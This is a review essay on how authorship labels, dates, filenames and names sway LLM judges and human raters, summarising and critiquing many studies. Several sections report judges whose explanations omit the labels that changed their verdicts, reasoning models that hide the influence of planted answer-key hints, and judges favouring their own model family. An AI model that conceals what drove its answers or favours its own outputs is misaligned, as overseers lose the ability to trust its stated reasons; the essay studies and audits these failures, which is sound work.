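Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, got a different result with logical fallacies. They used short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that something must be right because it is traditional. Each of 505 people rated 32 comments for logical accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, and then rated their trust in the commenter. Each participant saw either the same kind of label on every comment or no labels. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with some help from AI.

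| Label | Accuracy rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

The human label made people much more tolerant of bad reasoning, while the AI label made little difference compared with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. People who saw either of the mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read less carefully.

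GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels, three times each. An overall test detected a small effect of the label, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as experts didn't change this conclusion.

A model can give stable ratings and still be poor at distinguishing fallacious comments from sound ones. GPT-5.2 gave fallacious comments an average of 2.68 and sound ones 3.38, a gap of 0.70. The gap was 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who saw no label distinguished the two kinds better than any of the models, with a gap of around 1.4.

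### Task, model or design

Newer models do not fully explain the stable ratings, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also tested in the health experiment, where both gave higher scores to answers labelled as human. Model improvements since early 2025 could still explain some of the difference from the literary experiment, which nobody has repeated with the later models.

The task is a more plausible explanation. Readers can identify a fallacy from the comment alone, while trust in medical advice depends on facts that the answer may not prove, and judgements of literary style depend partly on taste. Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to labels varies with the task and the model. But they asked only the human participants about trust, the judgement that labels had changed in the health experiment. If the models had also rated their trust in the commenters, the results would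 show whether the kind of question matters when the text stays the same.

The measured effect probably also depends on whether the judge chooses between two texts or rates each one. A judge choosing between two similar texts can reverse its choice after a very small change in how it values them. Suppose the difference between the scores a judge would give two texts varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If a text scores 0.13 points higher with a human label than with an AI label, as it did with the people in the health experiment, swapping the labels produces a net shift of about 25 percentage points in the judge's choices. That is almost exactly the shift in the second literary experiment, so a large effect on choices could correspond to a small effect on ratings.

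A rating from 1 to 5 can also hide a small change. At temperature zero, a model whose confidence in a rating of 3 falls from 80% to 60% still writes 3. In the health experiment, the models gave 13 ratings for each answer, so a change in only one of them could move the average. The fallacy experiment used a single rating of logical accuracy. Measuring how much of the models' stability comes from this format would require the same models to judge the fallacious comments in pairs, with the labels exchanged.

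The design doesn't explain everything, since people also gave single ratings in the fallacy experiment, and their average ratings differed by 0.82 points between the AI and human labels. The three models were clearly less affected than people on that task.

### Labels required by EU law

Labels that identify AI text will become more common because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make the output detectable as artificial (European Commission, *Article 50*). Their methods must be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's material. The European Commission also excludes source code and short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols.

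Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to disclose deep fakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose such text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

The obligations apply from 2 August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems that were on the market before August.

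A machine-readable mark can affect a language model's judgement only if software passes it to the model in a form it can read. A visible notice is more likely to reach the model because it may be part of the page's text. The law doesn't require a matching "human" label, so the usual contrast will be between text with an AI notice and text without one. Some text without a notice will also be AI-generated, because the law makes an exception for editorial review. Abolghasemi and colleagues tested lists where every document had a tag and lists where none did, but not the mixture of labelled and unlabelled documents that the law is likely to produce.

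## Judges that follow a label without mentioning it

People often ask an LLM judge to explain its choice, partly to check its reasons. This check works only if the explanation mentions whatever influenced the choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* tests whether explanations do this, using pairs of responses with invented labels.

The researchers took 100 pairs of responses from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains answers to questions on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and LitBench contains short stories written to a prompt. Six models acted as judges. Each had to give the number of the better response, followed by a brief reason.

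The published prompt shows both responses and then a sentence about each, for example "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". Other labels described the source or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers used one kind of label at a time and ran every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. They calculated the cue acknowledgement rate, which is the share of a judge's written explanations that mention the label.

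### Dates

The table gives the results for five of the judges. Each shift is in percentage points towards the response with the 2025 label:

| Judge | Shift, ELI5 | Explanations mentioning the date, ELI5 | Shift, LitBench | Explanations mentioning the date, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
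| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift of all, 71 points on LitBench, and never mentioned the date on either dataset.

Mentioning the date didn't make a judge less sensitive to it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in more than half of its ELI5 explanations, but its judgments still shifted by about as much as those of GPT-4o, which never mentioned it.

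All five judges in the table shifted more on ELI5 than on LitBench. That is understandable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, while a story is not worse for its age. But even if the date deserved some weight on ELI5, a judge that relied on it should have given it as a reason.

### Source and education

The labels for source and education also moved the verdicts. These are the results on LitBench, with shifts in points towards "human" over "LLM" and towards "educated" over "uneducated":

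| Judge | Shift to "human" | Explanations mentioning the source | Shift to "educated" | Explanations mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

On ELI5, GPT-4o shifted by only 6 points towards "human" over "LLM", by 7 towards "human" over "unknown", and by 18 when the human was "a human expert in the field". None of its explanations mentioned the source. Qwen3-235B and Gemma mentioned education much more often on ELI5 than on LitBench, in 76% and 58% of their explanations respectively. The other four judges mentioned it in no more than 7%.

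The judges also favoured older authors over young ones, and no LitBench explanation mentioned age. Gender labels produced shifts of 6 points or less, in no consistent direction, and no explanation mentioned the labels.

On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its explanations, and its choices shifted by 0 points. A model's explanations can therefore mention a label that had no measurable net effect on its choices.

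### What the shift figures count

*The Judge Who Never Admits* defines its "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, which would be a flip rate. But its tables report the difference between two choice rates, which is a net shift.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a smaller and earlier study, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with source and date labels and found no explanation that mentioned either. It published choice rates, which don't show how many verdicts changed with the label. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The difference of 30 could come from as few as 30 changed verdicts, all towards the newer label, or as many as 86, with 58 towards the newer label and 28 the other way.

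With 100 pairs, the 30-point shift toward the newer label has a standard error of about 5 to 9 points, depending on how many verdicts changed, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in either case. Small shifts are harder to interpret. If GPT-4o's 6-point preference for "human" on ELI5 came from six changed verdicts, all in the same direction, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03). If 20 verdicts changed and split 13 to 7, chance could easily explain it (p = 0.26).

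The gender result has the same weakness. A net shift near zero shows that the judges had no consistent preference, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that they are effectively insensitive to gender labels.

Some choice rates in *The Silent Judge* may reflect changes that a simple ranking of labels can't explain. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 47% of pairs when it was labeled "unknown" and the second was labeled "human". It chose the first answer in only 43% of the same pairs when the labels were "LLM" and "unknown", respectively. If the judge ranks human above LLM and LLM above unknown, as Marioriyad and colleagues conclude, the second rate should be higher. The difference is only four pairs, though, so it may be noise.

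The 2026 paper reports a mean shift of 23 points for LitBench, but the figures in its tables average about 19. Neither paper reports choice rates without labels, so it is unclear whether the "2025" label raised the rates or the "1950" label lowered them.

All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The labels were also unusually prominent, since each was a full sentence just before the verdict. A model may treat such labels as a hint about the task, as it may with the nationality labels in Germani and Spitale's prompts.

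### Why the explanations left the label out

A judge that mentioned the label only when it altered the verdict would have a cue acknowledgement rate below 100% in this experiment, because the rate covers every explanation, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. When a verdict changes with the labels, at least one of the pair's two verdicts must differ from the one the judge would have given without labels. If the verdict changed on exactly 30 of GPT-4o's 100 ELI5 pairs, such a judge would mention the date in about 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15%.

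The date changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's verdicts, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Qwen3-235B's 57% mention rate is harder to interpret. The rate is far higher than the label's net effect would require, but the published figures don't show whether the mentions came in the pairs where the date affected the verdict.

The low rates are probably due partly to the format. As in the literary experiment with Queneau's styles, the judges chose first and explained afterwards, so their explanations only had to justify a choice they had already made.

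The instructions also called for a brief reason and, for ELI5, listed correctness and clarity as the criteria, which left little room to mention a date. In Chiang and Lee's test with conflicting web pages, GPT-4 mentioned a date in nearly every explanation. GPT-4 is an older model and the task was different, so whether a model mentions a label seems to depend at least partly on the prompt's instructions.

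### An answer hidden in the question's metadata

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which could reveal a label's influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including one that placed an answer in the question's metadata. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that, across all the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

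Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The metadata hint was a pair of tags containing an "answer key" that always gave a randomly chosen wrong option. Each model answered every question once without the hint and once with it. Young counted the hint as influential if the model switched to the option in the key. This happened 1,531 times, in about a quarter of the runs.

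Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning from each of those cases and decided whether it treated the hint as a basis for the answer. A second method searched for telltale words and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the percentage of influenced cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
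| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The metadata hint therefore went unacknowledged in 30% to 40% of the cases where it seems to have changed the answer. The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because a word search can find "professor" in reasoning that doesn't rely on the professor's opinion. The same ambiguity affects any cue acknowledgement rate. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a metadata hint that includes an 89% "success rate" and a claim of peer review, and it counts a reference to any of these details or to the answer itself as acknowledgement.

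Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. The overall rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's, but this rise is not evidence of progress because Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion. Young tested no closed commercial models, so these results are weak evidence about the leading ones.

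In some of the cases where a model didn't acknowledge the hint, the hint may not have influenced its answer. Young ran each prompt only once, and a model that is unsure of an answer will sometimes change it by chance. If it moves at random from the right option to one of the three wrong ones, it will land on the hinted option a third of the time, and Young would wrongly count the hint as influential.

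A simple word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short reply to that request would leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contained. Young's description of the gap as systematic suppression therefore goes further than the evidence.

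An answer key also differs from a date or a surname because a genuine key would be excellent evidence of the right answer, so it isn't strictly irrelevant metadata. The experiment measures whether models report the key's influence, but it can't show that they gave the key too much weight.

Reporting the influence doesn't remove it either. *CRoS* (2026) presents a training method meant to make a model's reasoning reflect what determines its answer. In one example, a number sequence problem, the trained model works out the correct answer, 1, and notes that the metadata suggests 0. It then answers 0, as do the six models it is compared with.

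### Exchanging the labels as an audit

An auditor who reads only explanations can miss a label that changed the verdict, as with GPT-4o and the dates, or believe that a factor mattered because the explanation names it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, looked for this second mistake in legal reasoning. They kept the facts of a case fixed, replaced the named statute or precedent with an unrelated one, and used the model's internal states to track its verdict as it developed. They conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

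An auditor can test whether a judge depends on a label by exchanging the labels and running the judge again, without relying on the judge's explanations. None of GPT-4o's 200 explanations in the ELI5 date test mentioned the date. Since at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, exchanging the labels on ten randomly chosen pairs would have exposed at least one change about 97% of the time. A single changed verdict could be noise, so the auditor also needs to measure how often verdicts change when the judge is rerun with the same labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* reports no such reruns and relies instead on temperature zero and a fixed random seed.

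The method detects only the effects of labels that the auditor thinks to swap. When a swap changes the verdict, the method doesn't show which of the two verdicts was right.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, extend the label swap to the explanations. They call a judge "cue-invariant" if neither its ranking nor measurable features of its explanation change when the labels do. Their judges compare summaries with no labels, true labels, false labels and a placebo, which is a credible badge that carries no information. Where the verdict under false labels matches the blind verdict, they convert both explanations into vectors and calculate

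δ = (1 − cos θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The result is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. This can reveal that a label changed the stated reasons even though the verdict stayed the same and the explanation never named the label. Explanations also vary from run to run, so the distance needs its own noise floor.

Tapwal and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each summary, citing passages from the source document. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it has to score and rank the summaries from the notes alone. They report that cues influenced these judges markedly less than judges asked directly for a verdict. The procedure makes it harder to invent reasons for a choice already made, but if the judge can see the labels while taking notes, they can still influence which passages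 it picks. Hiding the labels until the notes are finished would prevent that.

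## A changed filename, tested on models of 2026

Many of the judges described so far were models from 2024 or 2025, and the labels they were given often took up a whole sentence of the prompt. Sergey Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, tested newer models with a shorter label, the filename. In his single-author preprint *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026), three models marked the same texts under different filenames. Economics journals had begun to use an AI tool to check papers before publication, and Popov wanted to know whether such a tool would judge a text only on its words.

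Popov wrote the four texts without help from a language model and had published none of them. They were a 340-word exam answer, a 2,915-word assignment for a teaching certificate, and two texts of a little under 1,200 words each: an overview of junior chess in Wales and an extract from a book for the general public. He chose texts that were not very good, so that the marks had room to rise.

The plain filename was "Document.md". The other five added "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Gemini". Chen was included to test for the bias against Chinese authors that Germani and Spitale, of the University of Zurich, had found. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each marked every text 152 times under every filename, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 10,944 marks. The prompt asked for a mark from 0 to 10 for quality of writing, with one decimal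 place and no explanation. The replies therefore can't show whether a model would have mentioned the filename in an explanation, or whether reasoning first would have changed its mark.

### Average effects

Popov registered five comparisons between groups of labels before he ran the experiment. Their results imply these average changes from the plain filename, in points:

| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | Judge's own family | Other two model names |
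|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

His main test compared the three model names with "Sergey" and the plain filename combined. The model names lowered the mark by 0.09 points with Sol and 0.20 with Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Sonnet.

Sonnet's average was the same under the model names as under "Sergey", about 0.25 points above its average under the plain filename. Popov interprets Sonnet's result as a preference for machine authors over human ones, but the apparent preference comes entirely from including the plain filename in the comparison. Sonnet seems to give lower marks to a file with no name on it than to one with a person's or a model's name.

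No judge strongly favored its own family's name over its rivals' names. The difference was +0.05 for Argon, −0.04 for Sol and −0.10 for Sonnet.

Nearly all of these averages are statistically significant, because 152 repetitions leave little random error. But the significance tests apply only to these four texts. Sonnet's marks under model names, for example, were 0.15 points lower on the teaching assignment and about 0.2 points higher on each of the other texts. If the four texts are a sample of all the texts a judge might see, the choice of texts could account for all of Sonnet's averages. Some of the other judges' effects were more consistent across texts. Argon's penalty for model names and its small preference for its own family's name each had the same sign on all four.

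### Larger effects on single texts

An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points is only 1% or 2% of the scale. However, the models used less than half of the scale, since every mark fell between 2.5 and 6.8. The table compares each judge's range with the largest gap between two filenames on the same text, which for all three judges was on the book extract:

| Judge | Lowest and highest mark | Largest gap between filenames | Gap as a share of the range |
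|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.6 to 6.5 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.2 to 6.8 | 0.68 | 26% |

Sonnet's average marks for the texts it rated highest and lowest were 1.9 points apart. Changing the filename of the book extract changed the extract's mark by almost half that much.

The range is narrow partly because Popov chose mediocre texts. Some judges also compress the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The models gave the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points more than the human markers, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. This pattern clearly appeared in only two of four other essay sets. Where scores are compressed, a label effect of a given size can move an essay past more of its competitors.

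Popov's comparison of "Chen" with "Sergey" shows how effects on single texts can disappear from an average. A positive number means that "Chen" got the higher mark:

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess overview | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
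| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for the exam answer and 0.35 points less for the book extract, but the average difference across the four texts was close to zero, at −0.05. If the effect across all texts follows a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation (0.25) as these four, about one text in six would lose more than 0.3 points under the name Chen, and about one in twelve would gain more than 0.3. An auditor who looked only at the average would probably conclude that the judge was fair, but another author's gain doesn't compensate someone who submits a single text and loses 0.35 points.

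Two names are too few to support conclusions about groups of people. Chen is usually a surname and Sergey a first name, and neither is typical of British authors, so the comparison doesn't isolate ethnicity.

### Persistent and document-specific bias

Popov calls a label's average effect over all documents the persistent bias. The rest is document-specific. If e(l, d) is the effect of label l on a judge's mark for document d, then

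e(l, d) = p(l) + s(l, d),

where p is the persistent part and s the document-specific part. The persistent share is

Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(s)).

The share ranges from zero, when a label's effects on different texts have nothing in common, to 100%, when each label moves every text by the same amount.

Four texts are too few to estimate this share well, so Popov ran a second preregistered study. He wrote 30 briefs, ten each for academic texts, general essays and reports, and had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write a text for every brief. The same three judges each marked all 90 texts 12 times under each of eight filenames, which produced 25,920 marks. The two new filenames added "v2" and "from_Catherine".

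The table gives the persistent share in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Judge | Four human texts | 90 LLM texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.3 (50.8 to 94.9) | 63.6 (58.9 to 70.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.3 (9.5 to 87.7) | 17.6 (12.9 to 26.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.4 (53.1 to 92.1) | 62.7 (57.8 to 69.1) |

The estimates barely changed between the two studies, although the intervals for the human texts are very wide. Measured by their standard deviations, document-specific effects were about twice as large as persistent ones for Sonnet and about three quarters as large for Sol and Argon. Popov's conclusion that document-specific bias is at least as large as persistent bias therefore holds only for Sonnet. Even for Sol and Argon, though, the document-specific effects are large enough to make an average a poor guide to any one text.

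Popov corrected the shares for the noise that remains after a limited number of repetitions, so the remaining document-specific bias would appear again if someone marked the same text under the same filenames. Running one judge many times and averaging the marks doesn't remove this bias.

It may have little to do with authors, though. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's meaningless pseudo-words also changed results on single questions, and a few extra characters in a filename might do the same whatever they mean. Marking the texts under a filename that contains an invented word would show how much of the document-specific part depends on the label's meaning. The "v2" filename is close to such a control, but Popov's tables don't give its effect separately.

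The average effect was also more consistent in the second study. Model names scored lower than human names by 0.11 points with Sol, 0.12 with Sonnet and 0.13 with Argon. They scored lower on all 30 briefs with Sol and Argon, and on 26 with Sonnet. The preference for human labels that Haverals and Martin found in older models therefore persists, but it is small when a judge marks one text at a time.

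### A few favoured marks

Three values, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of Sonnet's marks on the human texts. A label that raises the average by a few tenths of a point therefore makes Sonnet give the higher of these values more often, rather than adding a few tenths to each mark.

Sonnet's marks for the exam answer averaged 3.56 under the plain filename, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and 4.25 under "Claude", with a standard deviation of 0.42. The figures would be similar if Sonnet gave only 3.5 and 4.5, with 4.5 in 6% of runs under the plain filename and in 75% under "Claude". In that case, if the pass mark were 4, the answer would usually fail under the plain filename and pass under "Claude".

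The judges' preference for certain marks may also explain part of the document-specific bias. A slight influence from the filename can change a text's score by a whole point if the judge places the text midway between two favoured marks, but has no effect if the text is firmly on one of them.

Other LLM judges also tend to repeat a few scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 Thai bar-exam essays that human examiners also marked, and gave every one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written comments were coherent legal analyses, so the problem lay in its scoring rather than its reading of the essays. Changing the scale doesn't necessarily help. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), judges given an unusual scale from 1.3 to 2.04 often answered 2.0.

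### Uploading the file

Popov's main experiments did not involve a real upload. OpenRouter, the service through which he reached the models, removes the names of uploaded files, so he wrote the filename into the prompt with the text. In an exploratory check, he gave Sonnet the exam answer in two other ways, using Anthropic's own software, where a Claude Opus model started the Sonnet runs:

| How Sonnet received the text | Plain filename | "Claude" | Difference |
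|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| In the prompt, through Anthropic's software | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file, through Anthropic's software | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

Popov attributes the change in the label effect to Sonnet reading the file with a tool instead of in the prompt. That can explain only the drop from +0.01 to −0.28. The earlier drop, from +0.69 to +0.01, happened when the text was still in the prompt and only the software around the model had changed. That software change also raised the plain file's mark by 2 points, more than any filename did.

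The check covers one model, one text and two filenames, so it can't show which delivery method generally produces the larger bias. But it does show that a label effect measured through one service may not be the same in a product built on the same model. Anyone who relies on such a product would need to test it by swapping the filenames there.

### Labels that name a model

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that model names had much larger effects. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The same models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. They chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

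Gemini chose its own posts in 45.3% of votes without labels, 11.3% when they were correctly labeled as Gemini's, and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's. Claude chose its own posts in 46.7% of votes without labels, 60% when they were correctly labeled as Claude's, and 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's. In most of these comparisons, the Gemini label lowered the posts' share of votes more than the Claude label raised it.

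Saraf and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that, under one set of false labels, the judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. In that condition, Gemini favoured its own posts when they were labelled as Claude's, and Claude gave 54.2% of its votes to its own posts when they were labelled as ChatGPT's. The models' reputations explain the results better.

The ratings moved less than the votes, by at most 12 points out of 100. That is equivalent to 1.2 points on Popov's scale, where the largest average effect was 0.28. The difference may come partly from the newer models and partly from the design, since Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles and highlight the largest of many shifts.

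A real model name carries a reputation, and when the judge is that same model, the name also identifies the text as the judge's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two by using the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model". Their judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients, such as characters or events, that a model had picked from a list of 200. The wording came from the list, so a judge couldn't recognise its own prose.

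All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other, with an overall gap of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Compared with the blind condition, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with full research proposals, which are closer to what people ask models to judge. The "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and the mark for novelty by 0.24, but lowered the mark for feasibility by 0.12. The effect on the overall mark is about 2% of the scale, compared with 7% for the story ingredients and 1% to 2% for Popov's filenames. The larger effect for story ingredients may therefore be specific to an unusual task with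 no clear right answer.

Popov's judges did not consistently favour their own family's name, perhaps because "from_Claude" is less direct than "your own". In his second study, Argon gave its own family's texts 0.16 points more under "Gemini" than under a rival's name, but the difference was only 0.02 for Sol and for Sonnet.

### Self-preference without a label

A judge can favour its own family's texts even when nothing identifies the author. Popov estimated this bias from the marks given under the plain filename, adjusting for each judge's strictness and the general quality of each family's texts. Sol gave its own family's texts 0.34 points more than expected and Argon gave its own 0.55 more, while Sonnet gave its own 0.28 less. For each judge, this difference is larger than the effect of putting its own name on those texts instead of a rival's.

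Medical answers show the same contrast. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the difference is 2.

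On 200 questions with hidden names, judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did. Showing the true names reduced this self-preference only slightly, to 1.15. But this measure can miss an effect of reputation. If the name "Claude Opus 5" made every judge, including Opus itself, move that model's answer up one place, the difference would stay the same.

The judges probably respond to something in the prose, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. Chae and colleagues ran a blind test with no prose to recognise, and self-preference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

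### A label that states a verdict

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared the effects of model names with those of labels that directly praise or criticise a plan. Four models judged plans for defending a computer network on a scale from 1 to 6. When a plan carried the judge's own name, its average score changed by between −0.26 and +0.33 points, and across the four models these changes cancelled out. When a deliberately bad plan carried the label "optimal defender", its average score rose by 1.68 points, from 1.76 to 3.44. Calling the best plan poor lowered its score by 0.44 points.

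The prompt gave the judges the network's structure and the strength of each defence, so they could have checked the claim. Clearer criteria helped somewhat. The mislabelled bad plan scored higher than the best plan had without a label in 26% of cases when the prompt asked about risk reduction, and in 43% when it listed vaguer criteria. With the vaguer criteria and free numerical scores, the figure was 71%. A filename such as "final_approved_version" might have a similar effect, but Popov's labels contained no such claims.

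### Removing the name or adding judges

Popov suggests scrambling the metadata before a model reads the text, which is easy to do. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that hiding who wrote each answer made debates between models more trustworthy by its measure. But a judge that prefers its own model family's writing will still prefer it, because removing the name doesn't change the prose.

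Popov also suggests averaging the marks of several models. Between "Chen" and "Sergey", the largest gap on any text falls from 0.35 points for a single judge to 0.16 for the average of all three. The 0.16-point gap is on the exam answer, where all three judges gave "Chen" the higher mark.

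## Author names and institutions on scientific papers

Scientific papers normally list their authors' names and institutions under the title. In single-blind review, the reviewers can see who wrote the paper. In double-blind review, the journal hides the authors and reviewers from each other. An editor who uses a language model can likewise give it the manuscript with or without the names.

Language models are already used in peer review. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) names three leading AI conferences, ICLR, AAAI and ICML, as examples of venues that use models in review or allow reviewers to use them. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews after feedback from a model, and an estimate that models had substantially altered up to 17% of the sentences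 in reviews at top computer-science conferences.

### Ten papers under forty names

Howell and colleagues adapted a method from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching CVs under different names. An employer would notice the same CV arriving twice, but a model doesn't remember earlier requests, so Howell's team could submit one manuscript thousands of times. They took ten recent articles from PNAS, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and attributed each to 40 invented authors at four real American universities. Two were prestigious, Harvard and Stanford, and the other two were public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus.

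GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played two roles. As editor, it scored each paper's quality from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As reviewer, it also scored the paper, wrote comments and recommended acceptance or rejection. Fifty runs of each combination of paper, name and university produced 80,000 responses per prompt. The blind condition added 500 per prompt.

| Comparison | Editor's score | Reviewer's score | Reviewer's rejections (percentage points) |
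|---|---|---|---|
| Named author instead of none | +1.3% | +1.0% | −1.7 |
| Low-prestige university instead of high-prestige | −1.0% | −0.6% | +0.5 |
| Woman instead of man | −0.2% | +0.1% (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Black author instead of white | −0.2% | −0.3% | +0.5 (not significant) |

The study's main result is a fall of 1.7 percentage points in rejections, about 25% of the mean rejection rate of 6.7%. This result is much less certain than the published standard error implies. The blind rejection rate was 8.2%, or 41 of 500 responses, where the mean rate would have produced 33 or 34. If the rejections were spread over several of the ten papers, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The researchers calculated the standard error by grouping responses by author name. That method is unreliable for a condition with only one group, and the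 blind responses presumably form a single group.

The evidence that prestige affects quality scores is stronger, because it comes from comparing two sets of 40,000 responses. The editor's scores fell in all three fields, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. These changes are small, since 1% of a score of 85 is less than a point. The effect of prestige on rejections only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

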